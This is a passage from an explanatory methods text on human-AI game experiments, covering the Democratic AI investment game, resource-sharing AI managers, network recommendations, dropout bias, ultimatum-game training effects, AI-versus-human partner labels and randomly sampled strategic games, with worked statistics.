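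The researchers also concluded from the Omit agent's results that a considerate partner need not lower the team's score. With many targets, the Omit agent's teams scored slightly more than the Ignorant agent's. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a difference than no difference, was below 1, but the researchers require a value below 1/3 for even moderate evidence that the teams were equally good. With few targets, the Ignorant agent's teams scored highest, and the Omit agent's teams were close behind.

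Participants could see the scores throughout, so they didn't overlook points for lack of information, as people in the coin game might have. But all of them received $5 however well the team did. If the points had been worth money, more people might have put up with a greedy partner. Repeating the study with a points-based bonus for half the participants would show how much of the preference remains when points are worth money.

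### From opinions to measurements

Giving a questionnaire after every game, rather than only at the end, records impressions while they are fresh and shows whether people judge the same partner consistently. At the end of Study 1, participants remembered only 82% of their coin-game partners well enough to describe them. But someone who has rated a partner's warmth 12 times can guess what the study is about. The ratings might also influence later choices, which researchers could check by having a random half of the participants choose before rating.

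Several questions per concept are better than one, because a person's slips and odd readings of a word partly cancel out. If answers to different questions about the same thing correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k questions as

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

If answers to different questions correlate at r = 0.5, one question has a reliability of 0.5, two have 0.67 and six have 0.86. The two warmth questions in the first coin study had a reliability of 0.93, which implies that answers to them correlated at about 0.87. Mayer and colleagues used a single question for each of eight impressions, so some weak effects in their results may just reflect noisy measurement.

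A reliable rating doesn't necessarily measure what it is meant to measure. The 2025 Hanabi rating adds up six answers about teamwork, understanding, trust, predictability and future performance. The sum is steadier than any one answer, but people can find a partner perfectly predictable and still not trust it. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) based their questions on theories of cooperation. One of their two scales covers how cooperative a partner is in a single task, including whether it makes its intentions visible and knows its limits. The other covers the feeling of being a team. In three studies with 409 people, both scales distinguished better partners from worse ones.

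Asking more questions also raises the chance of a false positive. With eight independent questions and no real difference between the partners, the chance that at least one gives p < .05 is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. In 2021, Siu and colleagues therefore corrected their final comparisons with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which tests the smallest of the eight p-values against 0.05/8, the next against 0.05/7, and so on. It is simpler to preregister one main outcome, such as which partner people choose for another paid game, and treat the rest as exploration.

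If that outcome disagrees with the score, the researchers should report both instead of seeking a measure that reconciles them. When the interception game had few targets, the Ignorant agent scored higher than the Omit agent, but 82% of the people who met both chose the Omit agent. A developer who knows both results can decide whether a slightly higher score justifies using a partner that most people would rather not play with.

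## Group investment games: collecting data from many people at once

In the coin game, each person judged an AI partner whose actions affected only the two of them. Other AI systems affect a whole group, for example by dividing shared money among members who may want different things. To build such a system, developers need data on how people respond to each other as well as to the system, so several people have to play at the same time.

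In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used voting to settle the disagreement between members. They trained an AI system to design a rule for sharing money that would win as many votes as possible from the people who play under it.

### Four players and a shared fund

Groups of four played an investment game. In every round, one player, the "head", received 10 coins. The three "tail" players each received the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. Each player privately decided how many coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players.

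Suppose the rule divides the fund equally. A coin in the fund becomes 1.6 coins, but the player who put it there gets back only 0.4. Everyone is therefore tempted to contribute nothing, though the group earns most if everyone contributes everything.

The researchers compared the AI's rule with three rules named after positions in political philosophy. The table shows what each rule pays out if the head player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each tail player contributes 2 of 2. The fund then holds 11 coins, which grow to 17.6.

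| Rule | How it divides the fund | Head player gets | Each tail player gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of their own coins that players contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player gets back only 2.5 coins after contributing 5, and would have done better to keep them. In an early experiment with 756 people, poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but the head player's contributions stayed flat. A popular rule therefore has to be generous to the poorer players without discouraging the richest one, who supplies much of the money, from contributing.

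### From recorded games to a new rule

Koster and colleagues first trained a network on records from about 4,000 pilot participants. The network predicts each player's next contribution from what all four players have contributed and received so far. It is a behaviour clone of an investor, similar to the clones used in Overcooked.

The simulated players also had to vote. In the pilot data, people's votes depended most on their payouts relative to the coins they started with, so the researchers set the probability of voting for rule A over rule B to

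P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.4 × D)),

where D is how much more the player receives over a whole game under A, divided by the player's coins per round. If a tail player with 2 coins per round receives 2 extra coins under A, D is 1 and the player votes for A with probability 0.8. The head player would need 10 extra coins to be equally likely to vote for A.

A second network took the coins and contributions in the current round as input and set each player's share of the fund. Reinforcement learning adjusted this network to win more simulated votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had performed best in a simulated tournament of hand-designed rules. Training took about ten million simulated games, far more than people could have played. The researchers then tested the learned rule with people, added the new records to the training data and repeated the process.

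The final rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, except that it paid players almost nothing unless they contributed about half their coins.

### Why the final test needed new people

A rule can win simulated votes because real people would like it or because the simulation models people inaccurately, and training rewards the rule equally in either case. Cicero's simulated games had the same weakness. A new rule also puts players in situations that may be missing from the records.

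Bringing back the pilot participants wouldn't have solved this, because they already knew the game and the simulation was built to fit their choices. The researchers used exclusion lists to keep earlier participants out, but they couldn't be certain that everyone was new because they recruited on two platforms and stored no identifying information.

Each new group played 10 practice rounds with equal sharing, then 10 rounds under the AI's rule and 10 under a rival rule, in counterbalanced order. The players then voted on which rule to use for four more paid rounds. If three of the four players chose a rule, the group got it with probability 3/4. Every vote raised the chance of getting that rule by the same amount, so nobody could gain by voting against their preference.

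| Rival | Voters | Votes for the AI's rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.1% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained with "rational" simulated players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

(The paper gives 2,508 participants for the first three comparisons, but the votes add up to 3,260. Its total for the first three experiments is also 776 higher than the sum of their separate sample sizes. The 2,508 therefore probably leaves out the 776 people who compared the AI's rule with the strict egalitarian one.)

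The AI's rule did not win in every condition. When players had the most unequal numbers of coins, it got 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is not reliably different from half.

The fourth comparison is the best evidence that the human data mattered. The researchers trained another rule in the same way, but with simulated players who learned to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. When players had unequal numbers of coins, this rule paid out mostly to the three tail players, who held three of the four votes. Real head players soon stopped contributing, and the group earned less. When all players had 10 coins, the two rules were nearly identical and equally popular. The 2019 Overcooked study lacked a control like this.

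The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. When poorer players contributed most of what they had, these referees rewarded them less than the AI's rule did. The voters didn't know which referee was human, so the result doesn't show whether people would accept an AI in this role.

### Sharing a resource that can run out

The fund in the investment game resets every round, unlike a fishery or a forest. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studied a game with a common pool of at most 200 units. In each round, a manager hands out units to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can't recover once it is empty.

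If the manager hands out the whole pool R and the players keep a fraction k of it, the next pool is 1.4(1 − k)R. The pool stays the same size if k = 1 − 1/1.4, or about 29%. Four players who keep everything in the first round share 200 units, while four who keep 29% in each of 40 rounds share nearly 2,300.

The researchers trained an AI manager with clones of human players to maximise the total that the players kept. They then tested it with 160 new groups, 40 for each of four managers. The pool usually collapsed when the manager always divided it equally. A manager that gave players units in proportion to what they had last returned prevented more collapses, but a player who once returned nothing got nothing for the rest of the game. This proportional rule was the best of the hand-designed ones, but players kept about 150% more with the AI manager, and the gains were more equal. The AI typically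 withheld units from uncooperative players for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer.

The clones learned from 537 human games. An earlier version of the paper, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), reports that over 200 of these games were played with a prototype of the AI manager. The clones had therefore learned partly from human-AI data, as Carroll and colleagues had suggested for Overcooked.

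The researchers also wrote a simple rule that imitates the AI manager. It divides a share w = (R/200)²² of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. The rule divides all of a full pool equally, but only about a third of a pool that is 95% full and a tenth of one that is 90% full. In a second experiment, players kept about as much under this rule as with the AI. A retrained AI manager later did slightly better than the rule, but people rated the rule fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play with it again.

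It isn't clear how much of this preference was for the rule itself. The instructions explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the AI manager's goal, which was for all players to make as much money as possible. People may have preferred the simple rule because it had been explained to them. To check this, the researchers could tell half the groups under each manager only its goal.

### Recommending links in a network

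In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), the AI system changed who interacted with whom. Groups of 16 people played 15 rounds of a game on a network. A player who cooperated paid 5 cents for each neighbour, and each neighbour gained 10 cents. The AI then recommended links to make or break, and the players could accept or refuse each recommendation.

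In the last round, 42.8% of players cooperated in groups with a fixed network, compared with 57.0% with random recommendations, 61.2% with a rule that separated cooperators from defectors, and 77.7% with the AI. The AI tended to move defectors into small neighbourhoods made up mostly of cooperators. A simple rule based on this pattern worked about as well.

The simulated players in this study were much simpler than neural networks. After the first round, a simulated player cooperated with probability

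1/(1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁s + β₂n + β₃q + θ))),

where s is the number of neighbours, n the number who are cooperating and q their share of the total. The researchers estimated the β values from human games. Each simulated player also drew its own θ, a general willingness to cooperate, and kept it for the whole game. This avoids the blending problem of the Overcooked clones, since a generous player stays generous.

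McKee and colleagues estimated these values from groups in the comparison conditions, so those groups must have played before the AI was trained. The researchers therefore can't have randomly assigned people between the AI and these earlier groups. The groups may have differed in other ways, such as when they were recruited, though this is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 percentage points. Cooperation also rose during the games with the AI and fell during the other games.

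Bots can also get such results without deep learning. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), bots that followed fixed rules and saw only their own part of the network raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%. The experiment had 1,024 people in 64 networks. The two studies' final rates aren't directly comparable because the games differed.

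### Getting a group to start and finish

An online group experiment can't start until every member of the group has arrived. *Conducting interactive experiments online* (Arechar, Gächter and Molleman, 2017) compared a group investment game played by 248 Mechanical Turk workers with the same game played by 72 people in university laboratories. A laboratory can schedule people in advance and invite a few spares to cover absences. Online attendance is hard to predict, so the researchers opened each session for 20 minutes and formed groups from whoever was ready. In a session with 100 places, the first 50 people usually arrived within five minutes.

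In the network study, people had to answer three questions about the rules correctly before they could play, and only 74.2% did. At that rate, filling a group of 16 takes about 22 people. McKee and colleagues paid a show-up fee to those who failed. Arechar and colleagues found that a large flat fee also helps groups fill quickly, because online workers notice it more than a promised bonus. Researchers should also pay people for time spent waiting for a group that doesn't fill.

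Once the game starts, everyone has to wait for the slowest player. If each player has a 5% chance of being slow in any round, a group of four has to wait in 19% of rounds and a group of 16 in 56%. Koster and colleagues gave the investors two minutes for most screens, warned players the first time they ran out of time and replaced them with a bot the second time. A timer doesn't show whether a player had a slow connection or wandered off, so it is worth asking the people removed what happened, as McKee and colleagues did.

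The replacement bots made random choices. They let the other players finish and get paid, but these players were now reacting to a bot, so the researchers excluded their games from the analysis. In the resource game, they excluded about 10% of games. If players drop out independently, that implies a dropout rate of about 2.6% per player. At that rate, they would have to exclude 34% of games with 16 players.

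McKee and colleagues instead let groups continue after players left. The groups ended with 14.6 people on average, so about 9% of players had left. At that rate, only about a quarter of groups would finish with all their players, and discarding the rest would have made the study much more expensive.

### What the platforms provide

Several programs can run live group experiments. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's free platform for them. The paper describes Empirica as an open-source framework for such experiments and oTree as a common tool for interactive games in economics and psychology. It says that both need substantial programming, but this assessment comes from a competitor. Arechar and colleagues built their own program, LIONESS, which forms groups as people arrive and deals with dropouts.

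Deliberate Lab lets researchers assemble chats, surveys and votes without writing code. Participants can read the instructions in a lobby before the researcher moves them into groups. They see a waiting screen until everyone in their group is ready. The researcher can see who is connected, send an attention check to anyone who seems inactive, and remove or replace people during a session. The platform also calculates bonuses. One team used it to run an election experiment with 1,000 people in 250 groups of four, each with two men. Researchers can also add language models as participants, which is useful for a trial run but doesn't show how people would behave.

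In its first year, the platform recorded 9,195 participant entries. People passed 75% of the 527 attention checks, and researchers removed 393 participants, or about 4% of entries. The true dropout rate was probably higher, since some people leave without being removed.

These controls can also introduce bias. A researcher who watches a session live and knows each group's condition may be more patient with some groups than with others. The remedy is a rule fixed in advance, as it is for the games that Carroll and colleagues removed.

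### How many observations a group provides

People in the same group react to each other, so their results are not independent. Let ρ now stand for the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between the results of two members of the same group. For a group of m people, the variance of the group's average is

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where σ² is the variance of individual results. With independent people, it would be σ²/m. The effective sample therefore shrinks by the same kind of factor as when one person plays several games. For groups of four and ρ = 0.3, it is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so 400 people provide about as much information as 210 independent ones.

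Larger groups reduce the effective sample size more. With 16 people per group and the same ρ, the factor is 5.5, so the 208 people who played with the network AI would count as about 38 independent people. Raising that number much would take more groups rather than more people per group, because 13 groups could never be worth more than 13/0.3, or about 43 independent people, however large they became.

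Each group provides one observation of a group-level outcome, such as the total kept from the resource pool. The 640 people in the first resource experiment therefore gave 40 results per manager. This is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations between groups, by the same calculation as for the Overcooked tests.

In the investment game, 54.5% of 1,744 votes went against the liberal egalitarian rule. That is 3.8 standard errors above half if the votes were independent, but 2.7 if the correlation within groups, ρ, was 0.3. Koster and colleagues avoided assuming independence by using a permutation test, which repeatedly flips the votes at random while preserving the correlation within each group and counts how often chance gives as large a majority. They found p < .001, which suggests that ρ was below about 0.17. A low value makes sense because a rule that pays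 more to the tail players often pays less to the head player, so members of a group have reasons to vote differently.

### When people leave because of the condition

Dropout wastes money and shrinks the sample even when it is random. It biases the results if one condition makes certain people or groups more likely to leave.

Suppose two sharing rules work equally well. Under each, half the groups cooperate and score 80, while the other half quarrel and score 40, so the true average is 60. Under rule A, 10% of both kinds of group lose a player and are excluded. Under rule B, 10% of the cooperative groups and 50% of the quarrelling ones are excluded. The average for A is still 60, but for B it is

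(0.45 × 80 + 0.25 × 40)/(0.45 + 0.25) ≈ 66.

Rule B now looks better because it drove away the groups in which it worked badly. Recruiting more people would only make researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

The resource game has this risk. Under the proportional rule, a player who once returned nothing received nothing in the remaining rounds, and might well have left. An overall loss of 10% of games doesn't show whether this happened, so researchers should report dropout separately for each condition. Arechar and colleagues compared dropout with and without the option to punish other players, and concluded that people most likely left for reasons unrelated to the game. That may not hold for a game that frustrates people more.

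Keeping incomplete groups doesn't remove the bias either. If 10 of 16 players cooperate and two defectors then leave, the cooperation rate rises from 62.5% to 71.4% even though nobody changed their behaviour. Researchers can check for this by following the same people from round to round. McKee and colleagues partly did this with a mixed-effects model that included a term for each participant and group.

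In the worst case, missing groups could account for one of the AI's majorities in the voting experiment. If 10% of the groups had dropped out, as in the resource game, and all their members would have voted against the AI's rule, its share against the strict egalitarian rule would fall from 66.1% to 59.5%, still a clear majority. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, it would fall from 54.5% to 49%.

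## The ultimatum game: what participants are told changes what they do

In the resource game, people may have preferred the simple sharing rule because the instructions had explained it to them. Instructions can also change how people play, even when the rules stay the same. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested the effect of telling people that their decisions will train an AI, as participants increasingly are told.

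In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total, giving up their own share to deny the proposer a larger one.

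*Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Participants who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to seek a fair share, even at a cost to themselves.

### Rejecting low offers to train an AI

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two such experiments. Everyone played 24 rounds as the responder. The proposer, labelled as an AI in half the rounds and as another participant in the rest, offered them between $1 and $6 out of $10. People in the training group saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round, while the control group saw neither. The training group also expected to meet this AI in a later session, with bonuses three times as large.

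In the first experiment, the 110 people in the training group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the 103 in the control group, with t = 2.62 and p = .01. A t value can be converted into an effect size with

d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. This gives d ≈ 0.36, a fairly small effect. The groups didn't differ on fair offers.

These people may just have wanted better offers for themselves in the later session, so the second experiment added a group whose AI would only face other people. People who expected to meet the AI rejected unfair offers more often than the control group (d ≈ 0.62), and so did those who would never meet it (d ≈ 0.69). The two training groups differed by only about 0.05 (95% margin of error about ±0.26). Expecting to meet the AI might matter a little, but most of the effect doesn't depend on it.

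Participants gave up very little money by rejecting an offer. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and 0.6 cents on average. People might be less willing to teach an AI fairness if it cost them a day's wages.

Self-interest still seems a poor explanation. In the three experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals, in some cases their own. They rejected low offers even when accepting would have paid them immediately and taught the AI to accept their own low offers later.

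Another possibility is a demand effect. A reminder in every round suggests that the researchers care about what the AI learns, and a picture of a webcam may make people feel watched. A better control group would have seen the same webcam with the words "Offer recorded for research". According to the university's account, the change in behavior also persisted after the researchers told people that their decisions were no longer training an AI. Kool regards this as a sign of habit. It could also mean that the reminders had made people think about fairness in general, since a wish to train the AI should have stopped mattering once the training stopped.

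### What a system learns from such data

Suppose an AI proposer learns how often people accept each offer x and then makes the offer that maximises its own expected share, (10 − x) × P(accept x). If people ordinarily accept $3 in 80% of cases and $4 in 90%, offering $3 earns the AI $5.60 on average and offering $4 earns it $5.40, so it offers $3. If people who know they are training it accept $3 in only 65% of cases, that offer earns just $4.55, and the AI switches to $4. It will then offer $4 to everyone, including people who would have taken $3.

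The participants would probably be pleased with this result. But a behaviour clone of these responders would reject more offers than people normally do, and an assistant that used the clone to bargain for someone would turn down deals its user wanted. The adjusted data may be a poor record of how people behave, even if it accurately records how they think an AI should behave.

People also don't always adjust their behavior in ways developers would welcome. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations. Users deliberately taught it racist and sexist language, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

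A notice may have less effect if people don't read it. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), participants could agree to AI training and then choose whether to read an explanation of how the training would use their data. Most agreed, and most didn't read the explanation. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed notice produced about the same reading times and behaviour as a short one.

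Treiman and colleagues conclude that disclosure alters the data only when people engage with it. But reading was voluntary, and people who care strongly about fairness may also be more likely to read the notice. Researchers could separate the effect of reading from this difference between people by requiring a random half of the participants to read the notice. It would also help to store the notice's exact wording with each record, along with whether the person opened it.

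### Partners labelled as people or machines

In the 2023 experiments, whether the low offer came from an AI or a person made no reliable difference. Treiman and colleagues suggest that participants may not have felt much toward an anonymous outline of a head on a screen. The AI or human label often matters more in games where people can take advantage of a partner.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 Mechanical Turk workers played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Half the workers played with a person and half with a bot, and within each half, the researchers told some workers the truth about their partner and others the opposite. This 2 × 2 design separates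 the effect of how a partner plays from the effect of what people believe the partner is.

People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, so the bot was slightly better at keeping cooperation going. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot, which cancelled the bot's advantage. The researchers told another 190 people that data suggested they would do better to treat the bot as if it were human, but this made essentially no difference.

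The ten-point difference partly reflects the bot's response to people. When people cooperated less, the bot lowered its expectations and became less likely to seek mutual cooperation, so a label can change the partner's behaviour too. The early rounds are less affected by this feedback. In the first round, the label had no significant effect. In the second, after allowing for the partner's first move, the odds of cooperating were about 60% higher when people were told their partner was human.

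Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, investigated why people cooperate less with machines. They mostly used games in which each player chose only once, so that nobody had a reputation to protect. They also asked participants what they expected their partner to do. The table shows how often people cooperated in five of the games, and how much a player gained by exploiting a cooperative partner.

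| Game | Gain from exploiting the partner | With a human | With an AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust, second player | $0.60 | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | $0.60 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | $0.60 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | Loses $1.00 | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last decision | $1.00 | 43% | 22% |

In the trust game, the first player could end the game with a small payment for both or trust the second player with a larger sum. The second player, knowing the first had cooperated, could then share the money or take it all. People expected AI partners to cooperate about as often as human partners, so distrust doesn't explain the gap in cooperation. In the reciprocity game, people who had exploited a kind partner also felt less guilty if the partner was an AI.

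The trust result is very strong, but the evidence from the prisoner's dilemma and chicken is weaker than it looks. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and reported p = .028 and p = .025. The usual two-tailed values are about .055 and .051. In the stag hunt, where a player gains nothing by exploiting a partner, the drop of about 6 points wasn't significant, but with around 100 people per group the margin of error was about 10 points, so the data don't rule out a drop as large as the one in the prisoner's dilemma.

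In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of three partners, described as a human, a rule-based AI and a language model. All three were in fact GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI. People cooperated in 54.0% of rounds with the supposed human, 47.5% with the supposed rule-based AI and 47.7% with the partner described as a language model.

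The difference between the human and language-model labels was 6.3 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 12. Jiang and colleagues also tested three other outcomes, and the overall effect of the label on cooperation (p = .040) would not be significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction for all four. Both men and women cooperated less with the acknowledged language model than with the supposed human. Only the 15 men also cooperated less with the supposed rule-based AI than with the supposed human, while the women cooperated slightly more with it.

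The order of the partners is also unclear. Jiang and colleagues say that each person met the partners in random order, but they also describe the experimenter playing the human in the third session. If the human label always came last, 100 earlier rounds of practice could explain some of the difference. The participants were all between 18 and 29 and already used language models, most of them daily.

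The size of the label effect also varies with the setting. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 people in Japan with the 604 Americans who had played the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma in an earlier study by Karpus and colleagues. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI partners as much as with humans. Conversation may matter too. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) let 126 people chat with a partner based on GPT-5.2 and found high cooperation, although the data on human partners came from an earlier experiment.

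What participants know about the machine's earnings also matters, because taking money from a program may hurt nobody. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* describes an experiment in which the machine's earnings went to its programmer, to another participant or to nobody, depending on the group. In the replications by Karpus and colleagues, people still exploited an AI in the trust game when its earnings went to an institution. If the instructions don't say who receives the earnings, participants may make different assumptions about whom they are hurting, if anyone.

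### Disclosure and deception

If researchers tell participants that their partner is an AI, that label will partly shape how the participants behave. Hiding the partner's nature conflicts with consent, because people can't agree to deal with a machine they don't know about. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a bot can't ask for permission to pass as human, since the question would reveal that it is a bot. They suggest that a society could agree in advance to let machines hide their nature in some situations, much as orchestras agreed to hold auditions behind a screen. The data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, quoted by Nature Middle East (2019), would prefer people to have a right to know in most situations that they are dealing with a machine.

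The audition comparison supports only a limited kind of secrecy. The jury knows about the screen and has agreed to it, but someone given a false label has not agreed to be misled.

Experimental economists also object to false labels because their field has a strong norm against deceiving participants. One reason for the norm is that an experiment with money works only if people believe the instructions. Someone who has learned that a "human partner" was a program may doubt the next laboratory's promise about payment. Online workers take part in many studies, so one team's deception can spoil another team's data. Psychologists more often accept deception if the research question justifies it and participants learn the truth afterwards.

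By this standard, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues deceived 340 of their 698 main participants, and Jiang and colleagues deceived all 30 of theirs. Many economists distinguish such false statements from withholding information, which is what Cicero's designers did in their Diplomacy games, though the difference may be slight for participants.

### Reducing the problem

Karpus and colleagues avoided false labels by making the AI's choices follow the pattern of earlier human choices. They could truthfully tell some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, while both kinds of partner behaved alike. This method works well for a single choice. It's harder to use in a long game, where the partner has to react, and it can't be used to test a new agent that doesn't play like people.

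Randomising what participants are told is useful when the wording may affect the data. A developer collecting bargaining data could tell a random half of participants that their choices will train an AI, and use only that half's data for training. Comparing the two halves would show how much the announcement changed behaviour, without misleading anyone. To detect an effect of d = 0.36 with 80% power, the developer would need about 2 × (2.8/0.36)² ≈ 121 people in each half.

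Researchers can also tell participants that their partner may be a human or an AI, and give the true odds. Participants then know what they are agreeing to, and everyone gets the same instructions. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* includes a condition of this kind, with an unknown partner, in five economic games.

People will still guess, and their guesses depend on how the partner plays. Suppose half the partners are AIs, and a participant thinks an AI is twice as likely as a person to defect without provocation. After one such defection, the participant's estimated probability that the partner is an AI rises from 1/2 to 2/3. An agent that plays badly is then more likely to be treated as a machine, which lowers its score further.

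Debriefing participants, or explaining the deception afterwards, is more respectful than never telling them, and it lets them withdraw their data. But by then it is too late for them to refuse the interaction, and learning that they were deceived makes them suspicious in the next study.

Researchers should also ask participants what they believed about their partner, because people sometimes doubt a label or recognise a machine that has none. In *Evaluating Social Engineering Risks in AI-based Interaction* (2026), 27.3% of participants took a language-model partner for a human. The published percentages would fit a sample of only 11 people, so the exact figure means little, but such mistakes affect any comparison of labels. If a quarter of the people told that they have a human partner think it is a machine and act accordingly, a measured gap of 10 points between the "human" and "machine"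 groups would be about 13 points among people who believe the label.

Researchers should ask participants about their partner before the debriefing, and should use an open question because "Did you suspect an AI?" invites a yes. Asking during the game may influence later choices, though Karpus and colleagues found that it didn't matter whether people made their prediction before or after their choice. Researchers shouldn't simply discard everyone who guessed wrong. If cooperative agents pass as human more often, discarding those participants would remove different kinds of people from each condition and undo the random assignment.

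## Thousands of small games: sampling tasks as well as people

In the experiments by Karpus and colleagues, people's cooperation rate was 41 percentage points lower with an AI than with a human in the trust game, but only 6 points lower in the stag hunt. Someone who had studied only the stag hunt might have concluded that people treat AI much as they treat other people. Adding ten thousand participants would have made the stag hunt estimate more precise without showing what happens in the trust game.

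Comparisons between AI partners have the same problem. Suppose partner B's advantage over partner A varies between tasks with a standard deviation of τ. If researchers compare the two in T randomly chosen tasks, with n independent comparisons in each, the variance of the average advantage is

τ²/T + σ²/(Tn),

where σ² is the variance between comparisons within a task. Extra participants shrink only the second term. With τ = 0.5 and five kitchens, the standard error can't fall below 0.5/√5, or about 0.22. That is too large to reliably detect an average advantage of 0.5, even with a million players. The five original Overcooked kitchens aren't a random sample either, since each poses a particular kind of difficulty.

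### Drawing games at random

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, sampled tasks on a large scale. They used the simplest games of strategy, in which two players each choose between two options at the same time. Eight numbers define such a game, a payoff for each player in each of the four outcomes. This is one of the games, with the participant's points first and the other player's second:

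| | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant chooses A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| Participant chooses B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

The other player never does worse with C than with D, so the participant should expect C and choose B, which earns 34 points. B and C together are also a Nash equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching alone. But someone who assumes the other player is equally likely to choose C or D expects 23.5 points from A and 24.5 from B, and may see little reason to prefer either.

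Payoffs could be any whole number from 1 to 50, which allows about 39 trillion games. The researchers drew payoffs at random, removed games with no equilibrium in which both players stick to one choice, and sorted the rest into 142 types by how the players rank the outcomes. In about seven eighths of the types, at least one player has a dominant option, meaning one that is better whatever the other player does. To limit these games' share of the sample, the researchers generated 3 games for each type in which both players have a dominant option, 8 where one player does and 22 where neither does. Games in which neither player has a dominant option make up about a third of the sample.

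This gave 1,208 games, or 2,416 when the two players' sides are counted separately. On Prolific, 4,673 people in the United States played 20 games each, making 93,460 choices in all. That is about 39 choices per side of a game, so the share of people choosing A has a margin of error of up to 16 percentage points for any one side. This would be poor data for a study of one game, but with thousands of games, a model can learn from many similar ones at once.

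### How much of the behaviour is predictable

It is hard to judge a theory's errors without knowing how much of people's behaviour anyone could predict. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict the share of people choosing each option from the eight payoffs, and used its accuracy on games left out of training as a ceiling. They then scored each theory by its completeness:

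(error of random guessing − error of the theory) / (error of random guessing − error of the network).

Chance variation in the measured shares adds about the same amount to every error, so it cancels out when one error is subtracted from another. But the ceiling is only what this network could reach with these data, and a larger dataset might raise it.

The Nash equilibrium was 22% complete. A standard behavioural model did much better, at 82%. It assumes that people dislike risk, treat the other player's choice as random, and choose the better option only with some probability. Leaving out risk, that probability for B is

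p(B) = 1/(1 + e^(−η × (expected payoff of B − expected payoff of A))).

The higher η is, the more reliably people choose what looks best to them. In the game above, with η = 0.2, people who think the other player is equally likely to choose either option choose B 55% of the time. Those who are sure the other player will choose C choose B 97% of the time.

Standard models use the same η for every game. Zhu and colleagues used a neural network to set η from each game's payoffs, along with a second value for how erratic people expect the other player to be. The rest of the model stayed readable, with everyone reasoning two steps ahead. The model's completeness rose to 96%. The standard models therefore fell short mainly because people are much more erratic in some games than in others.

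To find out what makes a game hard, the researchers looked for features of the payoffs that went with a low η and combined them into an index of complexity. Games tend to be harder if finding the equilibrium takes more steps of reasoning, or if each option is much better in some outcomes and much worse in others. In a preregistered follow-up with 500 new games and 1,008 new people, participants took longer over games with a higher index (r = 0.23) and were less sure of their choices (r = 0.24). These correlations are weak, each accounting for about 5% of the variation, though both measures are noisy.

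Some of the apparent difficulty may also be a lack of interest. Participants earned one cent per point in one randomly chosen game out of 20. In the example, choosing A when the other player chose C cost less than a cent on average, which gave participants little reason to work through the table. Raising the stakes for a random half of the participants would show how much of the erratic play comes from low effort.

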